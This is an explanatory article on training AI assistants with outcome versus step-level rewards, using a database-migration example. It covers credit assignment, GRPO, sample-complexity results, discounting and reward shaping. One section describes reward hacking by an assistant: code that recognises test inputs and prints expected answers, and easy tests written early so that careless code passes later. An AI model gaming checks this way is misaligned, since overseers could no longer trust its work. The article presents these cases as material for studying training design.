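# Training AI assistants on short, checkable steps or on long-term outcomes

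## Rewarding a step and rewarding a whole task

The AI assistants widely used today are large language models, programs that write text one small piece (a token) at a time, connected to software that lets them run commands, edit files and search the web. Developers first train the model on a great deal of human writing. They then improve it by reinforcement learning: the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and a training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers can score each small piece of work as the assistant does it, or wait and score how the whole job turned out. These options are the same for a job that takes a single reply, but can lead to very different scores for a job that takes hours.

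Suppose a company asks its assistant to move its software from an old database to a new one, and the job takes 40 steps. A step is one unit of the assistant's work that somebody can judge by itself, such as a line of reasoning, a command, a paragraph or a reply. At step 4 the assistant makes a full backup, which takes an hour and brings no visible improvement. At step 7 it chooses how the new database will store times, and it drops the time zones. The copying script still runs and the web pages still load. The error appears only when an engineer runs the monthly billing on the finished system and some charges land in the wrong month.

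Forty steps is an ordinary length for a run. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how trainers divide credit among a model's actions, puts typical runs of tool-using assistants at 10 to more than 100 turns. In one set-up it cites, where assistants fixed bugs in real software, the average run took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

### Rewards, values and advantages

Reinforcement learning has its own vocabulary, most of it plainer than it looks. The policy is the model under training, seen as a rule that gives every possible next action a probability. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the instruction to the end. A reward is a number that the trainer attaches to some point in the episode. Adding up the rewards from step t onwards gives the return, in which a discount factor γ, somewhere between 0 and 1, shrinks the later ones:

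G(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

A small change in the discount factor, γ, can greatly change how much a later reward counts toward an earlier step. If a successful migration earns a reward of 1 at step 40, that reward is discounted over 33 steps when the trainer evaluates step 7. It counts for about 0.03 with γ = 0.9 and about 0.72 with γ = 0.99. It counts in full at γ = 1 and not at all at γ = 0.

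The value of a point in the task is the total reward the model is expected to receive from there onwards, given how it currently behaves. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on training language models, defines the advantage of an action as how much better that action is than the model's average behaviour at the same point. This comparison includes later consequences.

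Suppose the model keeps the time zones in 80% of its attempts, and goes on to succeed 70% of the time when it keeps them and 20% of the time when it drops them. With no discounting, the value just before step 7 is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6. Keeping the time zones has an advantage of 0.7 − 0.6 = +0.1, and dropping them has an advantage of 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. A trainer who knew these two advantages would know what to encourage at step 7 and how strongly, but in practice trainers aren't given them.

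### How one score reaches forty actions

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses policy-gradient methods. Whatever their differences, their updates share one shape:

change in the model ∝ Ψ × ∇ log π(action | situation)

The first factor, Ψ, is a number for how good the action was. The second factor is the direction in which to adjust the model's internal settings to make that action more likely in that situation. The update makes the action more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

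The updates then depend on what the trainer uses for Ψ. The advantage would be the best choice because, as Lambert notes, it gives the least noisy updates in theory if the trainer can compute it accurately. The simplest choice is the episode's total score, which applies the same multiplier to all 40 actions. A failed migration then makes both the prudent backup at step 4 and the blunder at step 7 less likely, while a lucky success makes the blunder more likely. Zhang criticizes this with the example of a wrong tool call at turn 3, which gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

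This method is crude, but it works. Over many episodes, backups turn up more often among the successes than among the failures, so the upward nudges to step 4 outweigh the downward ones. The updates are noisy, but more attempts reduce the noise. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average score, also helps because it makes individual updates less erratic without changing their expected direction.

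A popular recipe builds its baseline from a group of attempts at the same task. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced it under the name group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. An older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to estimate value at every token. GRPO dispenses with that second model. The trainer samples a group of attempts, scores each one, and computes for attempt i:

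A(i) = (score of i − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If the assistant tries the migration ten times and succeeds twice, the mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Every action in a successful run therefore receives an advantage of (1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = +2, and every action in a failed run receives (0 − 0.2) / 0.4 = −0.5. These values distinguish successful runs from failed ones, but within a run, GRPO in this form gives the backup and the mistake the same advantage. *VeriGate* (2026), which proposes adding step-level scores to GRPO, also points out that when all the attempts in a group earn the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This is quite possible on a hard 40-step job, where all ten attempts might fail.

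Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions in an episode deserve credit or blame for its result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the question of which step caused the failure in a 50-step run. For short answers, spreading one score over the whole answer is an acceptable approximation. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that a single reward or pass/fail check becomes less informative as tasks lengthen, and that researchers repeatedly respond by constructing scores for individual steps.

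### The same migration, trained three ways

Outcome feedback is a reward given once, for the result of a whole episode. For the database migration, an engineer runs last month's billing on both databases and compares the totals. The episode earns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. This check catches the missing time zones without anyone having to anticipate them, but it doesn't show the model that step 7 caused the error. It also catches only errors that have appeared by the time the engineer looks. If the error had first appeared in the annual accounts, the failed migration would have earned 1.

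With step feedback, also called process supervision, the trainer judges every step, so the model doesn't have to infer from the final result which steps helped or hurt. But this requires 40 judgments per attempt. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for scoring the separate turns of long runs, lists the usual ways to get them, including step labels from people or machines, an extra trained model, and repeated continuations of the task from intermediate points. One common method uses a process reward model, which is trained to score individual steps. In the traditional form that Lambert describes, it marks each step as correct (+1), neutral (0) or incorrect (−1).

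Lambert observes that such labels reflect whether a step is correct, but not necessarily whether the model is on the right path. In the migration, the command at step 7 is valid and runs without an error, so even a careful scorer who checks only that will mark it +1. The backup is also valid and earns the same +1, so the scores don't reflect what matters about either step.

The third trainer also scores every step, but asks the overseer whether the step will help later. The overseer is an experienced database engineer. When she sees the time zones disappear at step 7, she remembers how billing works and gives the step a low score. She gives the backup a high score because something usually goes wrong around step 30. This kind of judgement, made before the result is known, is called approval. In the vocabulary above, she is estimating the advantage by eye. Her scores are only as good as her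 foresight, so if she has never worked on billing, step 7 will look fine to her too.

### What "short horizon" can mean

The horizon, in training, is how many steps, or how much time, lie between an action and the last consequence that counts. Under the single end verdict, the horizon of step 7 is 33 steps. (The word has a second use. Chen and colleagues treat horizon as a property of the task, namely the number of decisions it requires. In that sense the migration has a long horizon no matter how anybody trains the assistant.)

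Calling a training method "short-horizon" can mean any of three things. The judge may score something short, such as one command instead of a whole migration. Rewards may be credited only to recent steps, so that a reward at step 30 does not affect step 7. Or the judge may assess whether a step is correct now without considering where it leads. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on multi-step cheating, also treats the size of a step, the reach of the optimization and the foresight of the overseer as separate design choices.

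A method can score single steps and still assign credit across the whole task. *DeepSeekMath* tests scoring each reasoning step as well as scoring only at the end. When it scores each step, it gives every token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step and all later ones. Applied to the migration, this rule would reinforce step 7 by the sum of the 34 scores from steps 7 to 40. A disaster at step 30 would count against step 7 and every other step before it.

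The opposite combination is also possible. In myopic training, the trainer reinforces an action only by the reward it earns immediately, which amounts to setting γ = 0. Whether a model trained this way learns to make backups depends on who judges its actions. If the engineer foresees trouble at step 30 and rewards the backup at step 4, the model can learn to make backups, even though no reward from step 30 reaches step 4.

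| Training set-up | What the judge scores | How far back credit travels | How far ahead the judge looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the finished migration | All 40 steps together | To step 1 | No need to look ahead: the result is in |
| Step scores, with later scores added in | One step | To step 1 | Depends on the scorer |
| Step scores for correctness, myopic | One step | Nowhere | Not at all |
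| Step approval, myopic | One step | Nowhere | As far as the overseer can foresee |

### Ratings of single replies

Developers made the first widely used chatbots with a form of short-horizon training called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare replies to the same prompt. Developers then train a reward model to predict which replies people prefer, and reinforce the chatbot's replies that the reward model scores highly.

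OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is the standard example of rewarding a single reply. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how contractors ranked four to nine replies to a prompt to provide training data for a reward model. During reinforcement learning, the language model received a random customer prompt and wrote one reply, and the episode ended once the reward model had scored it. This set-up is called a bandit environment, after the slot machine, because each episode has one action and one reward. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formalizes it as a decision problem with a horizon of one step (T = 1) and contrasts it with the training of tool-using assistants, where T is greater than 1.

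According to Lambert, virtually all RLHF implementations set the discount factor to 1. This means that the first word of a reply counts as much as the last. In other settings, the same value would indicate a very far-sighted method, but in RLHF nothing that happens after the reply counts. If a user asks whether it is safe to delete the old database, and the assistant's confident "yes" pleases the rater, the reward is the same even if the deletion later turns out to have destroyed data the user needed.

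Raters could in principle consider a reply's later effects, and the InstructGPT contractors did have instructions to consider potential harm. But looking ahead is difficult for someone who sees only a prompt and a few replies and knows nothing about the person who asked. At one stage OpenAI had contractors mark, for evaluation, whether outputs were potentially harmful. It stopped because the question required "too much speculation about how the outputs would ultimately be used". Training on ratings of single replies therefore tends to be short-term in three senses: the judge scores one reply, training assigns credit only within that reply, and the judge can see little of what comes next.

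Developers have since moved towards longer horizons. Zhang traces the change from RLHF, with replies of around 500 tokens, to the training of reasoning models and then of assistants that act over many turns. According to Zhang, a reasoning model's single answer to a hard mathematics problem can exceed 30,000 tokens and earn a reward only for the final result. RLHF has a short horizon by default, but developers have to choose how long the horizon is in the newer forms of training.

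### Cheating in one step and in several

The choice matters partly because rewards often do not measure what developers want. A model in training will tend to find ways to earn high reward through behaviour the developers did not want, which is called reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues divide reward hacking into two categories, and both apply to the migration.

Suppose at step 33 the assistant has to write conversion code that passes a set of tests. It writes code that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers without converting anything. This is single-step reward hacking, in which one undesired action earns a high reward by itself.

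Now suppose that the assistant also wrote the tests, at step 12, and that they are correct but far too easy. A judge who checks the tests only for correctness won't mark them down. At step 33 the assistant writes careless code, which passes. This is multi-step reward hacking, which takes several actions that would not be enough on their own. The easy tests would have gained the assistant little if it had then written good code, and the careless code would have failed if the tests had been demanding.

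Training encourages the model to write easy tests at step 12 if the reward at step 33 also reinforces step 12. Scoring every step does not change this as long as later scores still count toward earlier steps. Myopic training removes the incentive because easy tests earn nothing extra at step 12, and Farquhar and colleagues based their MONA method on this fact. It does not prevent the model from writing code that prints the expected answers, because the cheating and the reward occur in the same step. Whether cheating spans one step or several also depends on how large a step is. If a judge scores steps 12 to 33 as one block, the easy tests become a single-step problem too, and the judge has much more to read before noticing them.

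A developer choosing a training set-up for the migration therefore needs answers to three questions. Why might forty small verdicts be easier to learn from than one large one, and by how much? What does an assistant trained on small verdicts fail to learn, or learn wrongly, about work whose results come late? As assistants take on jobs that run for hours or days, how does the choice affect oversight, which is the ability of people, or of tools they trust, to judge whether the work is sound and to correct it?

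## Theory: how much harder one final verdict is to learn from

Suppose each of the 40 steps in the database migration has a 90% chance of going right, the steps succeed or fail independently, and the migration works only if every step goes right. The assistant then succeeds in 0.9⁴⁰ of its attempts, or about 1 in 68. If each step has an 80% chance, the assistant succeeds in about 1 attempt in 7,500.

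A trainer who scores only the finished migration therefore gets little training signal. At 1 success in 68, about 86% of GRPO's groups of ten contain no success, so the model learns nothing from them. At 1 in 7,500, the same is true of nearly every group.

Even these odds are probably too high. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) chained school mathematics problems so that each answer fed into the next. Their small language model solved 82.8% of single problems. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved 68.5% of two-problem chains and 56.8% of three-problem chains, but it solved only 35% and 20%. They suggest that chains require skills that single problems don't, such as keeping track of intermediate results.

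### How much a verdict can teach

Information theory gives a rough measure of what the trainer loses. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. A verdict that nearly always comes out the same way carries much less, because the trainer could have guessed it. If the chance of success is p, a pass/fail verdict carries

−p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p) bits.

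| Chance that each step goes right | Attempts that succeed | One final verdict | 40 independent step verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 in 7,500 | 0.002 bits | 29 bits |
| 90% | 1 in 68 | 0.11 bits | 19 bits |
| 98.3% | 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 5 bits |

When the assistant gets each step right 90% of the time, the step verdicts carry about 170 times as much information as the final verdict. The ratio falls sharply as the assistant improves, from about 15,000 to 1 at 80% to only 5 to 1 at 98.3%. The trainer learns almost nothing from a final verdict when the assistant rarely succeeds at the whole task, but quite a lot when it succeeds half the time.

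*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) makes a similar count for ordinary reinforcement learning. When the reward is pass or fail, k attempts at a prompt yield at most k bits of useful information, however long the attempts are.

The last column of the table is an upper bound, because real step verdicts overlap. If the assistant misreads the layout of the old database at step 2, ten later steps may fail for the same reason, and the assistant then learns roughly one thing from the ten verdicts. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns of a related problem when a teacher model gives its student a signal at every token. Different tokens can push the student in nearly the same direction, so counting them can greatly overstate how much there is to learn.

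### Noise in a total

The final score doesn't have to be pass or fail. Suppose the engineer reports how many of the 40 steps went right, so that partial success counts. The trainer still has to find the effect of step 7 in a total that 39 other steps also move. If each step's reward has variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of the total over H steps is

H·σ²·[1 + (H − 1)·ρ].

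The noise variance grows in proportion to the number of steps when rewards are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), and to the square of that number when they are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1).

The number of episodes needed to detect a difference of a given size is proportional to the variance. A trainer who sees only the total therefore needs about 40 times as many episodes as one who sees step 7's own score if the rewards are uncorrelated, and 1,600 times as many if they are perfectly correlated. A correlation of 0.1 raises the figure from 40 to nearly 200.

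Some of this shared movement is easy to remove. A messy old database makes all 40 steps harder, and GRPO cancels that effect by comparing attempts at the same task. It can't cancel the effect of a misunderstanding that arises at step 2 of one attempt and spoils many of the later steps.

### Working out step scores from totals

A learner can do better than compare raw totals. A shopper whose receipts show only the total can still work out the price of milk from enough receipts for different baskets. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that something similar works in reinforcement learning, contrary to the common view that outcome feedback is fundamentally harder to learn from.

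Their learner has a stock of finished runs, each with one total. From a set of candidate scoring rules, it picks the one whose step scores add up most closely to the recorded totals. It uses that rule to fill in the missing step scores, and passes the completed data to any method that needs step rewards. With n runs, going through totals adds a shortfall from the best policy of at most about

H^(3/2) · √(C · log|R| / n),

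where |R| is the number of candidate rules and C measures how well the stored runs cover the behaviour of interest. To get this shortfall down to ε, the learner needs roughly H³·C·log|R|/ε² runs. The requirement grows as a power of the task's length, which is what "no harder up to polynomial factors" means. This is much better than exponential growth: 40³ is 64,000, while 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion.

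The result depends heavily on coverage. Suppose a good policy makes a backup in 80% of its runs, while only 20% of the stored runs contain one. The ratio for that action is 4, and C is the largest such ratio over all situations, actions and policies considered. Jia and colleagues showed that this step-by-step ratio is enough, even though the labels describe whole runs. A more obvious analysis would compare whole runs, where a ratio of 2 at each of 40 steps could multiply to 2⁴⁰.

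This result is surprising because errors in the step scores could cancel. A scoring rule might give the early steps five points too many and the late steps five too few. If these errors are the same in every run, they do no harm, because the totals are still right for every policy. Errors that vary from run to run are easier to detect. Suppose many runs pass through the same situation at step 20. What happens next depends only on that situation, not on how the run got there, so the errors after step 20 can't keep cancelling earlier errors that differ between runs. Some totals will be wrong, and the learner will reject the rule.

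The argument requires that different runs can reach the same situation, which is a problem for language models. A model's situation is usually all the text so far, so two runs with different histories never reach the same one. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss a method that trains language models on preferences between replies. In that setting, step coverage essentially turns back into whole-run coverage, and the saving disappears. The argument fits a robot arm better, because the arm can reach the same position by many routes. The migration falls in between, because two different histories may leave the database in the same condition but will leave the assistant with different transcripts.

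In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) worked out more exactly how much extra data is needed to learn from a single total. They also study stored runs with good coverage, and assume that each step earns between 0 and 1 and that the aim is the highest total. Their method needs on the order of H⁴/ε² runs, and they prove that no method can improve on this, apart from logarithmic factors. Earlier theorists had put the corresponding lower bound for step feedback at H³/ε². Learning from the single total therefore adds a factor of H to the number of runs needed, or something like 40 times as much data for the migration.

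The fourth power comes from the hard case used in the proof, where the recorded label is either 0 or H, so its noise is about as large as H. After n runs, the estimated value of each step is still off by about H/√n. The learner has H steps to get right, so it can fall short by about H²/√n in total, and setting this equal to ε gives n = H⁴/ε². Each step offers only two actions, and chance plays no part in what follows them, so the difficulty comes entirely from compressing H scores into one.

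### Which step scores can safely be added up

A developer can also get step scores from final results by restarting the task from an intermediate point many times and counting how often it ends well. One score for an action is the chance of success after taking it, called the Q-value in reinforcement learning. Another is the advantage, which is the Q-value minus the average chance of success at that point.

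Jia and colleagues proved that the advantage is a sound choice. Their proof uses the fact that the total advantage a new policy collects, measured against an old policy, equals the new policy's expected reward minus the old policy's. The old policy's expected reward is fixed, so the policy that collects the most advantage also has the highest expected reward, even if the old policy is poor.

Q-values lack this property. Suppose the assistant can choose between two conversion scripts. The quick one gives the migration a 60% chance of success whatever the assistant does next. The careful one guarantees success if the assistant runs it correctly at the next step. The assistant currently always picks the quick script, and would run the careful one incorrectly if it picked it.

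Over these two steps, the quick script earns Q-values of 0.6 and 0.6, for a total of 1.2. The careful script, run correctly, earns 0 and then 1, for a total of 1. A trainer who adds up Q-values teaches the assistant to prefer the quick script, because the sum counts the same 60% twice. The advantages are 0 and 0 for the quick script, and −0.6 and +1 for the careful one. The careful script's total is now higher by 0.4, which is exactly how much better it is.

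Jia and colleagues construct a case in which training with Q-values as rewards loses at least a third of the maximum reward. They note that this is a practical concern because language-model training commonly uses Q-values this way. The loss comes from summing Q-values over steps, since at any single step Q-values and advantages rank the available actions identically.

### When the learner has to explore

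All these guarantees for learning from totals assume that a good set of runs is already available. An assistant in training usually has to produce its own runs, which may not include good ones.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this setting that learns from final results in a number of episodes proportional to H³/ε², about one factor of H more than a comparable method needs with step rewards. The result assumes that the task has limited "coverability", which roughly means that some fixed mix of data would cover every policy the learner might consider.

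Their learner has to estimate the rewards and choose its policy together, because doing one after the other can leave it stuck on a worse option. Imagine a two-step task in which the first step is always worth 0.20. At the second step, option A is worth 0.20 and option B is worth 0.19. A learner that has tried only B has seen totals of 0.39. Those totals also fit a false rule in which the first step is worth nothing, A is worth 0.38 and B is worth 0.39. If the learner adopts that rule and then plans with it, it will never try A, so further experience won't correct the mistake.

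The same paper contains a much worse example, also with only two steps. The assistant has to find a hidden direction in a space with d dimensions. It picks a direction at the first step. The closer its guess, the higher the reward at the first step and the lower the reward at the second, by the same amount. The total reward is therefore constant, except for a small bonus when the guess is very close.

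With step feedback, the learner can follow the hot-and-cold clue and needs on the order of d²/ε² episodes. With only the total, it has to try one direction after another, and the number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with d. In the version used in the proof, every wrong direction succeeds two-thirds of the time and the right one succeeds seven-ninths of the time. In 100 dimensions, the learner would have to tell apart more than 600 million directions by their success rates.

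### When every step has to be right

Ren and Xie found a different exponential barrier that applies even when stored data has good coverage. Suppose a run has 40 steps, each with one right action and one wrong one, and earns 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. If the actions in the stored runs were chosen at random, the right one appears half the time at every step, so the coverage ratio is only 2. But only about one run in 1.1 trillion gets all 40 steps right. By their bound, a learner needs at least 275 billion stored runs to come within 1/8 of the best policy on average. If each step were marked right or wrong, a single run would be enough, because the learner could keep the actions marked right and switch the others.

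This result differs from Jia and colleagues' because they assume the total reward is a sum of step rewards. With a sum, a run with 39 right steps scores better than a run with 20, and the learner can work out which steps helped, whereas both runs score 0 under the all-or-nothing rule.

Treating the final 0 or 1 as a reward for the last step would not get around this, even though a sum with one non-zero term is still a sum. The reward at step 40 would depend on everything the assistant had done before, so the description of the situation at that step would have to include the whole history. The coverage ratio would then rise from 2 to 2⁴⁰, and the theorem's guarantee would become as weak as Ren and Xie's bound requires.

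The hot-and-cold task is also consistent with the theorem about stored data. Stored runs that covered every possible direction would have an enormous coverage ratio, and the ratio could be small only if the runs already contained the right direction many times. The theorem assumes that somebody has already done the searching, which is the only hard part.

Even if the engineer gives the migration just one score at the end, it matters what she scores. If she reports only whether last month's bills match, she is close to the all-or-nothing case. If she reports what share of the charges match, an attempt with one mistake usually scores better than an attempt with ten, and the learner can learn from the difference.

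### Comparing the exponents

| Result | Range of the total reward | Episodes with outcome feedback | Episodes with step feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, stored runs | 0 to 1 | H³/ε² is enough | The same, up to powers of H |
| Chen, Jia and colleagues, new attempts | 0 to 1 | H³/ε² is enough | About one factor of H fewer |
| Ren and Xie, stored runs | 0 to H | H⁴/ε² | At least H³/ε² |

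(The table leaves out coverage, the number of candidate rules and logarithmic factors.)

Comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons down a column, because both sides of a row use the same reward scale. The papers scale rewards differently, so the same ε can be a much stricter requirement in one paper than in another. An ε of 0.05 is 5% of the maximum when the total reward runs from 0 to 1, but only about 0.1% when it runs from 0 to 40. The columns therefore don't show that Ren and Xie's learner is less efficient than the others. If it only had to come within a given percentage of the maximum, ε would grow in proportion to H, and H⁴/ε² would become H² divided by the square of that percentage. Even then the comparison wouldn't be fair, because a total capped at 1 allows a single step to provide the whole reward, and Ren and Xie's scaling doesn't.

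### What changes with a pretrained model

The exponential results describe learners that start by guessing. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) analyses one that begins with equal probabilities for every step of a chain of reasoning. It needs on the order of 2^H/H samples if it is rewarded only for a correct final answer, but roughly H·log H if it is also rewarded for the reasoning before its first mistake.

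A pretrained model starts far ahead of this. The assistant at the beginning of this section already got each step right 90% of the time, so it succeeded once in 68 attempts rather than once in a trillion.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) includes this head start in its theory. If the starting model gives the correct answer with probability α, the number of scored attempts needed for training grows with 1/α + 1/ε. That number is manageable when α is 1/68, but when the model does hardly better than chance, it can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. With accurate step rewards, it grows only in proportion to length. In the paper's simulations, step rewards improved results on questions that the starting model almost never got right, while outcome rewards did not. The setting it analyses is much simpler than real training: only the model's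 last layer learns, every question has exactly one correct answer, and the step judge never makes a mistake.

Trainers can also raise the starting success rate without scoring any steps, by training on shorter tasks first. Motwani and colleagues trained their model on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, scoring only the final answer. Training on chains of up to three raised its success on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6%, so it had more successes to learn from when it began training on chains of four. Training on chains of five from the start brought no improvement on long chains. Motwani and colleagues also prove, in a simplified setting, that working up from short tasks needs exponentially fewer samples than training at full length, and gives a learning signal comparable to that of step rewards.

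Some limits of the theory are harder to overcome. Several of these guarantees bound the number of episodes needed but not the computing time. They assume that the learner can search every candidate scoring rule for the best fit, which nobody can do for a model with billions of parameters, and that a true or nearly true rule is among the candidates. GRPO doesn't try to solve for step scores, so it may do far worse than an ideal learner with the same data. The lower bounds are also imperfect guides, because they concern the hardest tasks in a family and a learner that starts with no information about which action is right, whereas a pretrained model usually has some.

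Jia and colleagues conclude that if outcome feedback does worse in practice, the likely cause is the algorithms rather than a lack of information in the data. This is reasonable where coverage is good and partial success shows up in the total, but much less convincing for a long task with an all-or-nothing check, where Ren and Xie show that the information is missing. Only experiments can show how large the gap is for real models.

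### When the step judge is wrong

So far we have assumed that the step scores are correct. In practice they usually come from a trained model or a hurried person, and small errors in them can add up over a long task.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a toy writing task. A model writes a string using the letters a, b and c, and any string without a c is acceptable. A judge guides the choice of each letter. It correctly rules out c, but slightly overrates strings that have just added an a. If it overrates them by a fraction ε, the gap between the model's mix of strings and the correct mix grows like ε·√H, where H is the string's length, until the two mixes barely overlap.

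With an error of 10%, the model picks "a" about 52.4% of the time instead of the correct 50%. Over 40 letters this adds about one extra "a", which is well within ordinary random variation. Over 4,000 letters it adds about 95, or three standard deviations, which anyone comparing the strings could notice. The judge's bias is the same at every step, so its effect adds up, while random variation partly cancels out.

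A judge that is one step late can be worse. If the score after each step reflects only the quality of the work up to the step before, every option at the current step gets the same score, so the judge gives no guidance. In the migration, the missing time zones would not affect the score until step 8.

The late score is still useful if the assistant can go back. Rohatgi and colleagues designed a procedure that sometimes erases the assistant's latest work, with a probability that depends on the judge's scores. If a reliable check of the finished answer is also available, the procedure produces the correct mix of answers even when the step judge is wrong by a constant factor. It takes more computing time than writing straight through, needing on the order of H³ moves to finish an answer, or H² with a refinement, instead of H steps.

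These results apply to generating answers with a finished model, not to training. But a trainer who reinforces whatever the judge prefers would push the model in the same direction, so a small consistent bias is a reasonable worry there too. Going back also requires steps that the assistant can undo. It can easily erase a sentence, but if it has deleted the old database without a backup, it can't restore the data after a low score at the next step.

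## Theory: what a shortened horizon gets wrong

A trainer can avoid much of the difficulty of learning from a single final judgment by counting only an action's early consequences, but the assistant may then learn to prefer the wrong action.

Suppose the copying script in the migration has a bug. The assistant can patch it quickly, which earns a reward of 1 now and nothing later. Or it can write tests first, which earns nothing now and a reward of 3 after two steps. With a discount factor of γ, the patch is worth 1 and the tests are worth 3γ². The tests are worth more only if γ is above 1/√3, or about 0.58.

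A one-step learner (γ = 0) always patches. More data doesn't help, because its objective excludes the reward of 3. The threshold for γ also rises with the delay. If the reward arrived 33 steps later, the distance from step 7 of the migration to step 40, γ would have to exceed 0.967.

Once γ is past the threshold, raising it further doesn't change the best policy. Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, call this threshold the Blackwell discount factor, and it exists for any task with finitely many situations and actions. In patch-or-test it is 0.58, which corresponds to a horizon of 1/(1 − 0.58), or about 2.4 steps. A learner with a longer horizon than this can choose correctly without taking the whole future into account.

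Below that point, a longer horizon can be worse than a shorter one. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small task where the learner takes the left branch at very low and very high discount factors and the right branch in between. Patch-or-test shows the same pattern if the patch also earns 4 ten steps later, which makes patching worth 5 in total and testing 3. The one-step learner patches, which is now correct, and so does a learner with γ = 0.95. A learner with γ = 0.8 writes tests because it gives enough weight to the 3 but almost none to the 4.

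A short horizon can also make a learner take too many risks, as *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) shows for agents that have to stay solvent to keep working. Suppose a safe action earns 1 point per step, while a risky one earns 1.5 but has a 10% chance of ending the job. With four steps left, the risk is worth taking because there is little to lose. A learner that always counts only the current step and the next three will therefore take the risk every time, and will earn about 15 points on average from a 40-step job. The best policy takes the safe action for the first 36 steps and the risky one for the last four, and earns about 41 on average.

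### Bonuses for progress

The trainer could fix patch-or-test by giving the assistant a reward of 1.5 as soon as it writes tests. Adding rewards to guide a learner is called reward shaping, and it can go badly wrong.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted a learner to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a first attempt, they rewarded the learner for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point (quoted in Klassen, 2016, lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

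Klassen gives a simplified version in which the learner loses 1 point for every move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If the trainer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction, moving forward earns a net 2 points and moving back still loses 1. Going forward and back therefore gains 1 point each time. With no time limit, the learner can earn more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal.

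An assistant that earns a bonus for each new test could keep adding trivial tests. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer runs or a delayed finish. Giving the bonus only once stops the assistant from collecting it repeatedly, but can still change which run scores best. Suppose a patch is worth 1 and tests would save only 0.3 later. A single bonus of 1.5 raises the value of the tests to 1.8, so the assistant writes tests when it should patch.

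### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids this. The trainer assigns every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be an estimate of how close the job is to completion. Moving from s to s′ then earns an extra

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

A rise in the potential adds to the learner's reward, and a fall subtracts from it. On the bicycle, a potential that rises by 3 with each move forward also falls by 3 with each move back. These changes cancel, so going forward and back lowers the total reward by 2, as it did before the trainer added any bonus.

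The proof is short. Over a run of H steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᴴ·Φ(s_H) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the final potential is zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left, which depends on where the task starts, and the learner can't affect that. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best. This is true for any Φ, even a poorly chosen one.

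*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also includes a converse result, that any other kind of added reward may lead to a worse policy unless the trainer knows more about the task. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that for a learner that keeps a table of value estimates, potential-based bonuses have the same effect as starting the estimates at the potential, Φ. Experience then corrects the estimates, so a bad potential can slow learning but does no lasting harm.

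The guarantee does not hold for a learner with a short horizon. In patch-or-test with no discounting, the accurate potential is the most the learner could still earn, which is 3 at the start, 3 after writing tests and 0 after patching. The misleading potential is 5 just after the patch and 0 everywhere else.

| Rewards | Patch: steps 1, 2, 3 | Total | Tests: steps 1, 2, 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
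| Original | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 3 | 3 |
| With accurate potential | −2, 0, 0 | −2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| With misleading potential | 6, −5, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 3 | 3 |

Writing tests has the higher total in every row, so a learner that counts all three steps always chooses it. A one-step learner counts only the first number in each list. It writes tests with the accurate potential, but with the misleading one it patches, because 6 is greater than 0 and it doesn't count the later −5 that would cancel the bonus.

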